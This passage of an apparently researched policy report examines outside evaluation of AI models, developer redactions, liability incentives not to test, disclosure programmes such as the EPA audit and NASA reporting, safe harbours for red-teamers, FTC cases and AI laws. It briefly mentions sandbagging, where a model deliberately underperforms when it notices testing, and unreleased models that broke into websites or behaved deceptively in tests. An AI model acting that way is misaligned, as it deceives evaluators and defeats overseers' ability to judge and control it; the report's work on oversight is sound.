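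The main difference between the companies is access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic with "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and a large number of transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

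The agreements also vary in how independent the evaluator is likely to be. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desks. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He welcomed all four choices but thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's promise.

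OpenAI chose the subjects of its first assessments, which focus on alignment (whether a model follows its developer's intentions) and on safeguards. None is designed to check whether a product performs as advertised. Evaluators could still come across a capability shortfall, but a developer has less need to restrict what they publish if it decides what they test.

### Whether a rule about secrets can hide a weak result

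The companies have a good reason to protect some information. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. An evaluator with employee-like access may see which training methods worked and which failed, and a rival that learned this could skip many expensive experiments. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so leaks between companies are a practical concern. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models in one and probed its public systems in the other, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

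A rule meant to protect technical secrets can also cover an embarrassing result. In its assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, METR explained that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which would include any new test result not yet published. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model completes only 40% of a type of office task that its developer advertises as routine. A rival could use that result to win customers, even though it wouldn't help the rival train a better model. Under a rule this broad, the developer could redact the result as commercially sensitive without claiming that it revealed any technique.

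Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. That should protect the 40% figure unless OpenAI has another reason to remove it, which it often will. A person familiar with the companies' earlier dealings told Reuters that the information the companies consider secret can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If a model did badly because of a particular training method, an account of the failure could also reveal the method, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether OpenAI wanted to hide the failure or the method.

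Evaluators can at least tell readers that something is missing. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Transluce and Apollo can say how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. In the economic models of disclosure, buyers are misled when they can't tell a hidden result from one that never existed, and a notice of redaction removes that doubt.

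Readers still have to guess whether the redacted evidence was bad. Investors would probably have liked much of what Anthropic cut from METR's assessment, since it concerned faster progress. If developers also redact flattering evidence, a redaction is only a weak sign of an embarrassing result. A developer hiding a bad result then benefits from other developers' honest redactions, much as a firm hiding a bad test result benefits when other firms are silent because they have no result to report.

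An independent reviewer could read the full version and judge the redactions. METR did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, and METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including how much they covered and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about redactions to that committee. The committee can compare the two versions, but it belongs to the organisation under assessment, and customers won't see the complete findings.

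Two other conditions in the OpenAI agreements could conceal a shortfall without any redaction. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This does little harm to customers, who can't buy those models, but investors and regulators may care a great deal whether OpenAI's next model is as capable as the company has suggested. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against misunderstandings and gossip, but it could also exclude the evidence of motive that is hardest to find elsewhere, such as an engineer's remark that managers dropped a test because they expected a poor score. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

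Anthropic has let METR publish some uncomfortable findings. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation is a reason to doubt the 1.9 estimate.

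The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a serious safety criticism, but commercially it is closer to praise because it implies that the models were more capable than Anthropic had acknowledged. Neither document shows how Anthropic would respond if METR wanted to report that a flagship model was much weaker than customers believed.

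### Weak abilities and blocked ones

Safeguards create a further problem for outsiders, because a low score can mean either that a model lacks an ability or that its safeguards are blocking it. Suppose one model can answer 80% of a set of biology questions but its safeguards block half of those answers, while another has no safeguards and can answer only 40%. Both score 40%, but a regulator should treat them differently, since a criminal who gets around the safeguards would gain far more from the first. A drug company choosing a research assistant would also want to know which model has safeguards, because it might be able to get them relaxed.

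If the model openly refuses to answer, the evaluator can count the refusals and report them separately. If an undisclosed safeguard instead makes answers vaguer or passes the question to a weaker model, the evaluator would have no refusals to count. They could repeat the test many times and still mistake the safeguard's effect for a lack of knowledge. More elicitation might not help either, because better prompts could set off the same safeguard.

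Because of this uncertainty, the developer can cite the low score as evidence that the model isn't dangerous and, if customers complain, attribute the same score to safeguards. An outside evaluator could contradict either claim only by testing the model with the safeguards removed.

For GPT-5, OpenAI let outside specialists in cybersecurity and biology test the model both with and without its safeguards. It also gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, and asked them how much it would help a novice. Some evaluators could read the model's written reasoning, which can reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse because it has noticed that it is being tested. By default, however, OpenAI gives evaluators the version it intends to release. Evaluators can't ask for a version without a particular safeguard unless they know the safeguard exists, so a full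 list of active safeguards may be as valuable as the model itself.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a developer that saw their test questions in advance could train its model on them. OpenAI agreed to keep no record of evaluators' data where necessary. Evaluators have to trust both that promise and that the model they are testing is the one customers will get.

### What happens after a bad finding

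Publishing findings matters less if developers don't act on them. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that developers had acted on outsiders' findings. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports on leading AI models, which government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

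Casper's team classified 211 of the findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described something that could be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the team's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a concrete measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly attributed it to the finding.

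The 86% is therefore not the share of problems that developers ignored. A company may have fixed a fault privately before the report came out, or released a better model without mentioning the outsider who found the problem. Some fixes are safer to keep quiet, because attackers could use a detailed announcement to target older versions. Developers may have kept quiet about others for commercial reasons, since crediting an evaluator with a fix confirms that the product was faulty. The study can't separate these explanations.

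The sample may also understate the number of bad findings. It contains only published reports, and some evaluators' contracts required the developer's approval before publication. Any finding that a developer blocked, or that an evaluator left out to keep its access, is missing from the 1,120.

It can be easy for a developer to show how it responded to outside reviewers. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it asked outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst harm a criminal could do with them. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Readers could see what the outsiders had changed, although a review of methods was less damaging to OpenAI than admitting that a product was unsafe would have been.

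Governments did little more than companies. The researchers found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs and checks that the repairs worked. The agreements of autumn 2026 mostly concern access and publication. Transluce's published terms say that OpenAI's board committee will receive the full findings, but they do not require OpenAI to tell the public what it does about them.

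## Laws that punish knowledge, and ways to make disclosure safe

When a developer's staff or an outside evaluator finds a fault in its model, the developer also acquires evidence that a court or regulator could use against it. If it had never tested, it would have no such evidence to hand over. Lawyers have studied this problem mostly in the chemical industry, where a product can take decades to make anyone ill. Regulators and researchers have since devised several protections for people who test or report. These mainly address fines, lawsuits and lost access, but a developer whose model has weak capabilities could also lose sales.

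### Why a manufacturer may prefer not to know

Wagner (1997) argues in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American courts in effect reward manufacturers for not testing. Someone who blames a product for an illness must show that the product more likely than not caused it. Courts require some scientific research showing that the product can cause such an illness, and some courts insist on studies of people exposed to it. If nobody has done the research, the victim usually can't win.

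Victims are poorly equipped to test a product themselves. The manufacturer knows what is in it and may keep the recipe as a trade secret. In the 1990s a cancer test on animals cost $2 million to $4 million, and the federal government took about six to eight years to study one chemical. A manufacturer that runs no tests can therefore expect that, for most products, nobody else will run them either, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

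When a manufacturer tests its product, it risks producing the evidence that victims lack. Some states offer a "state-of-the-art" defence, which protects a company from liability for dangers that the best testing of the time could not have found. But not every state accepts this defence, and plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that the company's testing fell slightly short, and the company's bad results then count against it.

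A hypothetical example shows how large the incentive not to test could be. Suppose a product already on sale has a 10% chance of causing a disease, and the company would owe $500 million in damages if victims proved the link. They have a 5% chance of proving it if the company doesn't test, and a 60% chance if the company tests, finds the danger and keeps selling. The company's expected damages are $2.5 million without the test and $30 million with it, not including the cost of the test.

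Wagner recommends testing before launch because the company could then change or drop a dangerous product and avoid most of the larger bill. Her argument is strongest for a product that people have already used for years, because a new test can't undo their exposure. She also limits it to harms that appear late and have many possible causes, since someone whose skin burns on contact with a cleaning fluid doesn't need a laboratory study to show what happened.

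When Wagner wrote, no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Fear of lawsuits would help to explain this, but she describes other causes. A company that proves a common chemical safe also helps every competitor that sells it. Many departments work on a product's design, so managers may wrongly assume that someone else has done the safety tests. Those managers may also have changed jobs before any harm appears. The lack of tests therefore can't show how much of the problem comes from liability law.

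Ignorance can also fail to protect a company. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004) collects cases in which manufacturers resisted safety research. Between 1975 and 1980, Johnson & Johnson received 150 complaints of the more serious kind about its tampons, but a court found that it had never studied whether tampons were linked to vaginal infection. Federal researchers studied the resulting outbreak of toxic shock syndrome and identified the bacterial cause. Scientists at A.H. Robins complained in memos that the company had too little safety data on its contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield. A court later cited substantial evidence that the company had consciously decided not to test the device, and claims over it drove the company into bankruptcy.

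Another of her cases suggests that the maker of a safe product can suffer from not testing it. Merrell Dow did little research on Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, which contributed to its early losses in court. Later studies found that the drug caused birth defects extremely rarely, if at all.

Wagner still considers ignorance an effective strategy, because these companies avoided responsibility for years and were exposed largely by public research. Court records contain only the cases in which the strategy eventually failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often it works.

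The argument should apply best to AI when only a large test would reveal the harm. A customer who loses money by following a chatbot's false advice can save the conversation as evidence. But if a hiring program wrongly ranks some groups of applicants lower, each rejected applicant sees only one decision. A patient whom Epic's sepsis program missed may struggle to prove that an earlier alert would have helped, even when a study of thousands of patients shows that the program misses most cases. In these situations, the developer's own test could be a victim's best evidence.

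### Duties to test and to warn

American courts recognise a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must keep up with research as an expert would, and must test and inspect its product. The amount of testing should match the danger. In Wagner's view, a company that sells a potentially toxic product without any testing has therefore broken this duty.

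A victim who sues over the breach must still prove that the product caused the illness, which may require the research that the company failed to do. Wagner describes this reasoning as circular. The duty has more force when a victim can trace an injury to a particular object. Courts have applied it to a truck part and to tubing used in heart procedures.

The duty to warn has a similar weakness. A manufacturer must warn customers about dangers it knew of or should have known of, and the "should have known" standard is meant to stop it from benefiting from ignorance. But a company that never tested can dispute what a reasonable test would have found, whereas one with a bad result on file clearly knew of the danger. In either case, the victim must also prove causation.

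A court could make a manufacturer that had not tested its product prove that the product was harmless. Wagner cites cases in which courts have already shifted the burden of proof, partly because the defendant had better access to the evidence. This would give companies a strong reason to test, but it could also make them pay for illnesses their products did not cause. The risk is real, since the science that cleared the drug Bendectin came after the early lawsuits.

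### How liability affects the incentive to hide results

The economic models of disclosure discussed earlier mostly leave out liability. Polinsky and Shavell added it to theirs and found that its effect depends on whether the company must pay for all the harm its product does or only for harm caused by carelessness.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Let x be the amount it spends on care for each unit, and r(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. The court requires the level of care that minimises

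r(x)E[h] + x,

where E[h] is the average harm in an accident. A company that spends less than this saves some money on care but has to pay for accidents, which costs it more overall. Companies therefore meet the standard and owe nothing.

Under negligence, buyers bear the harm that remains, so they still want to know how dangerous the product is, and a company with a bad result still gains by hiding it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that all their findings for the case without liability also hold under negligence. In their model, however, negligence means carelessness in manufacturing. A court might separately punish a company for concealing what it knew, which would change the company's incentive to hide a bad result.

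Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about a bad test result, so the company gains nothing by hiding it.

In the earlier example, the harm to each buyer is equally likely to be $0 or $8. Setting aside what the company spends on care, suppose it must now compensate every buyer in full.

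| What the company knows | Most profitable price | Buyers | Compensation per buyer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product is harmless | $5 | 5 million | $0 | $25 million |
| It has not tested | $7 | 3 million | $4 on average | $9 million |
| The harm is $8 | $9 | 1 million | $8 | $1 million |

After a bad test result, the company raises its price to cover the compensation, so fewer people buy. The higher price deters buyers as a warning would, even if they never see the result.

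Under strict liability, a test is worth $4 million to the company, the same as under mandatory disclosure without liability. The cheapest test costs more than that, so nobody tests. Strict liability removes the reason to hide results, but it may not give companies enough reason to test.

Polinsky and Shavell also consider buyers who can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals. If careless buyers lose their right to compensation, a company under strict liability has a reason to publish bad news, because buyers who know the danger can take the right precautions, which reduces what the company has to pay.

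These results depend on victims being fully compensated. For that to happen, a victim has to notice the harm, connect it to the product, bring a claim and recover the whole loss. Wagner criticised an earlier paper by Shavell for assuming that victims could get their evidence from someone other than the manufacturer. If they can't, a company may escape paying even under strict liability.

The company must also be able to pay when the claims arrive. Asbestos liability, for example, bankrupted the manufacturer Johns-Manville. If buyers in the illustration expect to recover only half of their losses, the risk matters to them again. If they also assume that the product of a company that discloses nothing does the average harm of $4, a company that knows its product does $8 of harm earns $4 million by hiding this and $1 million by disclosing it.

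### Section 8(e) and the audit programme

By contrast, Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about new evidence of a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that the rule was a response to manufacturers that had been slow to disclose dangers, and gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

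EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) says that evidence is reportable if it reasonably supports the conclusion that a risk exists, even if the company is not certain. If a chemical causes tumours in animals, for example, the company should not withhold the finding because it thinks other evidence outweighs it. It must also consider reporting serious effects of chemicals still under development, even if it believes nobody has been exposed.

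However, section 8(e) covers only what a company already knows. GAO (1994), a report by the auditing agency of the US Congress, found that the law did not require companies to test new chemicals and that they generally did not do so voluntarily. The EPA often had to estimate a new chemical's toxicity from chemicals with similar molecules, and its own study had found that this method was not always accurate. GAO (2005) reported the same lack of testing. In 2016, Congress gave the EPA stronger powers to order tests.

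The penalties for late reporting created another problem. A company that searched its files and found an old study it should have reported would have discovered its own violation. Companies complained that the EPA's fines were high enough to discourage them from looking. The EPA denied that it had changed its interpretation of the rule, but in February 1991 it offered a one-time Compliance Audit Program on these terms:

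- The company searched its records and sent in every reportable study it had failed to submit.
- It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million.
- In return, the EPA dropped all other civil claims under section 8(e) over those studies.
- The company accepted that each late study was a violation, which could count against it if it broke section 8(e) again.
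- If the company left out a study that it should have reported, the EPA could still seek the ordinary penalties.

The EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out of the programme. It later let companies with large archives request more time, but said it would look unfavourably on requests from those that had sent nothing by late November (EPA, 1991).

Companies submitted 11,000 studies, according to Wagner, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. The EPA Alumni Association puts the total number of substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at more than 20,000. If both figures count studies the same way, this programme could account for about half the total.

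This is good evidence that companies held many unreported results, and that a predictable, limited penalty could get them to report those results. It does not show that they had hidden 11,000 serious dangers. A company reached the $1 million cap with 167 animal studies, after which it could submit more with no further penalty and gain protection from later ones. It therefore had good reason to submit doubtful cases too. Some companies may also have sincerely disagreed with the EPA about what they had to report.

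The programme protected manufacturers only from penalties for reporting late. Victims could still sue, and the EPA could still restrict the chemical. A company could limit the risk of lawsuits by claiming confidentiality, but it had to justify the claim and supply an edited copy for the public. That copy could replace the chemical's exact name with a generic one, so a reader might learn that a solvent caused tumours but not which solvent. A company could also, in principle, hide an alarming study among hundreds of unimportant ones, although the EPA required a summary of the harmful effects with each submission.

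Laws that let companies keep their internal audits secret are easier to abuse than the EPA's programme. The programme gave companies relief for handing over a study, whereas an audit privilege may let them keep it out of court. Wagner lists state privilege laws among the rules that help companies conceal information. If AI developers had such a privilege, they could run their most worrying tests as part of a protected audit and show customers only the favourable results.

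Penalty caps also have to be rare. If companies expect a new cap every few years, they can withhold bad results until the next one.

### Aviation safety reports

Aviation has permanent protection for disclosure, though it mostly covers individuals. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood a similar approach instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

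The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a system for reporting mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. Air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Someone who breaks a flying rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or a licence suspension. The violation must have been unintentional, must not involve a crime or an accident, and must not show that the person is unfit to fly. The person must also have had no FAA violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation if it learns about the event from another source, but it waives the punishment. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to its public database.

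People have filed roughly two million reports, which suggests that they trust the system. We can't tell from that number how many crashes the reports have prevented, or how common any mistake is, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported.

A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed a mistake may file a report mainly for self-protection. This does little harm, because the waiver excludes deliberate violations and leaves other evidence usable. A similar system for AI could protect an engineer who reports that a test was skipped or a result altered. An independent body would have to run it, since few engineers would admit this to the managers who ordered it. The engineer's report should not give the employer immunity, because the employer could then ask staff to report every problem and treat each one as settled.

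### Safe harbours for outside testers of AI

The main AI proposals protect outside testers from the developer. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows the developer's rules for disclosing faults. The technical one is a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

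Testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon requires asking it for that help, which usually breaks the terms of use. Automatic systems may then close the tester's account before anyone at the company considers the purpose. Longpre and colleagues wrote that developers had suspended some researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account also interrupts a researcher's other work with the model.

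They described effects that are harder to see. Researchers may pick a less sensitive subject, delay publication or share a finding only with close contacts. Some developers run access programmes for researchers, but applicants without connections at the company may never get an answer. They based these observations on their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues, so the problems are plausible, but it is unclear how common they are.

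Security researchers already had more protection than AI safety researchers. In 2022, according to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. Congress had also encouraged companies to reward and protect people who find security flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that this encouragement did not extend to AI safety research.

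In July 2023, prominent AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven leading developers its authors had studied offered comprehensive protection. The brief says that few companies empower outside researchers "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". This commercial motive is the authors' explanation, not an admission by a developer. A company might also fear that criminals would pose as researchers.

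Longpre and colleagues proposed two ways to deal with people who pose as researchers. Developers could let trusted universities or non-profits decide whose accounts to protect, or they could keep the decision and give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. The first is safer for a critic of the company, because an outside organization judges whether the research is legitimate.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, written by many of the same researchers in March 2025, extended the idea by proposing coordinated flaw reporting. Testers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of faults and offer a safe harbour to those who sent them. A central body would pass each report to everyone the flaw affected, since a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other models.

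In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for people who find software flaws, published a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for organisations to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). In March OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty (Pinkston, 2026, *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting AI Agent Vulnerabilities*). OpenAI already invited reports of security flaws, and the new programme extends this to serious misuse and safety risks that are not security flaws in the usual sense.

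Neither step is a general promise by the leading developers. HackerOne's standard protects a researcher only when the company under test has adopted it. A bounty pays for the kinds of fault the developer has chosen to hear about, and how well it protects researchers depends on its detailed terms. The embedded assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the autumn help a few selected organisations but do nothing for a university researcher with an ordinary account.

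Developers could also use a safe harbour to delay bad news. Security researchers commonly give a company time to repair a flaw before they publish it. If an AI developer's rules set no deadline, a tester who wants to keep the protection may have to wait indefinitely. The developer might also decide what counts as good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* reasonably excludes research intended for extortion, and advises testers to ask in advance about borderline conduct. But asking gives the company a chance to refuse. A fixed publication date and an independent judge of disputes would make both problems less likely.

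The safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues has a larger gap for anyone who wants to measure a capability shortfall. They define safety research as provoking unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. Checking whether a model can reconcile a set of accounts involves no forbidden behaviour, so a researcher would probably not need the safe harbour to run the test. But if a DeWitt clause in the licence restricted publishing the score, the researcher might need protection that this definition would not clearly provide. The vendor could therefore remain free to suppress the results of an ordinary performance test.

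### Whether any protection covers lost sales

None of these arrangements compensates a company for customers who leave after reading a poor result, but some reduce the loss, mainly by making it harder for customers to connect the result with the product. Under the EPA's programme, a company could ask to hide the exact name of its chemical. NASA's public reports do not identify the airline. An AI developer might likewise be more willing to report a failed test to a shared database that left out the name of its model.

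Anonymous reports can still improve safety. An engineer can learn from a near miss without knowing which airline was involved, and a developer can check its own model for a fault found in another. But when a test reveals a capability shortfall, anonymity usually removes the information a buyer needs. A hospital choosing between two sepsis programs, for example, has to know which one missed patients.

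Delaying publication can protect some of a developer's sales without hiding a test result permanently. Suppose a tester finds that a model often adds up invoices incorrectly and gives the developer 90 days before publishing. If the developer can fix the fault in that time, it can announce the fix and the fault together. But if the fix will take a new generation of models, the delay only gives the developer three more months to sell the current model to customers who don't know about the fault.

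A developer could also promise to cover customers' losses when its model performs worse than advertised. If customers trusted the promise, a poor test result would worry them less, much as strict liability makes buyers indifferent to risk in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The promise would have to cover more than an ordinary refund, because a company that builds its work around a weak model may lose far more than the subscription fee. The developer would still bear the cost of a weak product. In the illustration, a company whose product does $8 of harm earns only $1 million whether or not it publishes the result.

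## Requiring developers to test and to report shortfalls

Safe harbours and penalty caps make disclosure less risky, but developers can still choose to say nothing. Lawmakers can instead require developers to test their products or publish their findings. American advertising law already does this to a degree, because companies must have evidence for factual claims about their products. Newer AI laws require developers to assess their most powerful models, though mainly for catastrophic dangers. A developer whose product is weak but not dangerous can often comply with both kinds of law by avoiding precise claims.

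### Advertising claims need evidence first

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that a company must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about its product before publishing the claim. Such a claim implies that the company has a basis for it, and customers would rely on it less if they knew there was none. A company that publishes a claim without a reasonable basis therefore breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

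The evidence a company needs depends on the product and the claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. A claim that an AI system reads X-rays as well as a radiologist would need much stronger evidence than a claim that it sorts holiday photographs. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company must have those tests.

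Evidence gathered later can still help the company. The FTC may decide not to sue over a claim that has proved true, or may impose a narrower order. But it won't wait while the company gathers evidence it should already have had.

This rule removes an advantage that manufacturers get from ignorance in injury lawsuits. Under advertising law, a company that makes a claim can break the law simply by not having tested it.

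### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a program that predicts whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other models, and said it had trained the program on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor trained the underlying model, which students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis and released publicly. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

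Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, but Workado never tested the program on such text. The company took its 98.3% figure from the students' results for academic text. The students had also published results for a non-academic mix of human and AI text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said the program was 53% accurate on general text and compared it to a coin toss. The FTC had mislabelled the lower of the students' two figures as accuracy, and the comparison was too harsh. If people wrote half of the texts and both figures came from the same test, the model must have correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, while a coin toss would clear only half. The program still fell far short of its advertised accuracy on either measure.

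Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 forbids it to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. That evidence must be sufficient when weighed against all the relevant and reliable evidence, so Workado can't rely on one favorable test and ignore several unfavorable ones. It must keep its test plans and data, its reasons for choosing them, and any tests in its possession that contradict its claims. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine, but each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

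Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to go further and make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. One also asked that the detector's measured performance appear on the company's website. The FTC declined, replying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough protection.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), an earlier description of the settlement, listed a duty to publicly post a statement of the supporting evidence within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions such a provision in its definitions but doesn't contain one. The mention may be left over from an earlier draft, since the FTC's April summary of the terms didn't list the duty either. Workado's customers must therefore trust that the evidence exists, although the FTC can demand to see it.

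The FTC had brought a similar case against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a final order in February 2025, the company paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. DoNotPay's case is closer to pure ignorance than that of Workado, which could have read the unfavourable results on the same students' work that its advertised figure came from.

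Both companies got into trouble because they made claims that someone could check. "Our most capable model yet" is harder for the FTC to check than an advertised figure of 98.3%, so the substantiation rule could lead some developers to make vaguer claims. The rule also lets a company keep its evidence private, so customers learn about a shortfall only if the FTC investigates and publishes its findings.

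### The FTC's inquiries in 2026

The FTC began investigating the largest AI developers in summer 2026, and a spokesperson confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The immediate cause was a series of incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

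The FTC could compare the companies' marketing with their internal records to check whether their claims matched their own test results. Nothing public indicates that it has found a mismatch, or that it is looking for weak products as well as unsafe ones. A group of state attorneys general has gone further on safety claims, suing OpenAI on October 14 for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot is.

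On October 26, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

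In an investigation like this, a developer benefits from having good evidence for its claims. But if it made no precise claim, an unflattering internal test is only another document that investigators can subpoena.

### What the AI laws require

The European Union, California and New York have laws aimed specifically at powerful AI models. The table compares these laws with American advertising law, the federal government's voluntary framework, and a Senate bill.

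| Rule | Must the developer test? | Who chooses the test? | Must it report bad results? | Does it cover weak performance? | What can silence cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US advertising law | Only if it makes an objective claim | The developer, by standards experts accept | No, but it can't ignore them when making a claim | Yes | An FTC order, then fines for violating it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for the most powerful models | Mostly the developer, under common standards | To the EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | Partly, through notes on a model's limitations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
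| California's SB 53 | It must follow its own published safety framework | The developer | In summary, for models it releases | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | The developer | Much as in California | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US voluntary framework | No | The government | Unknown | Apparently not | No known penalty |
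| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Yes | The Department of Energy | To the department | Mainly no | At least $1 million a day |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a real duty to test. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods. It presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

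Signatories must assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Before putting the model on the market, they must send the AI Office a report that includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant tests. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless they qualify for an exception.

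The code also requires developers to try about as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it would. Customers would be interested in the resulting scores too, but they may see only a summary.

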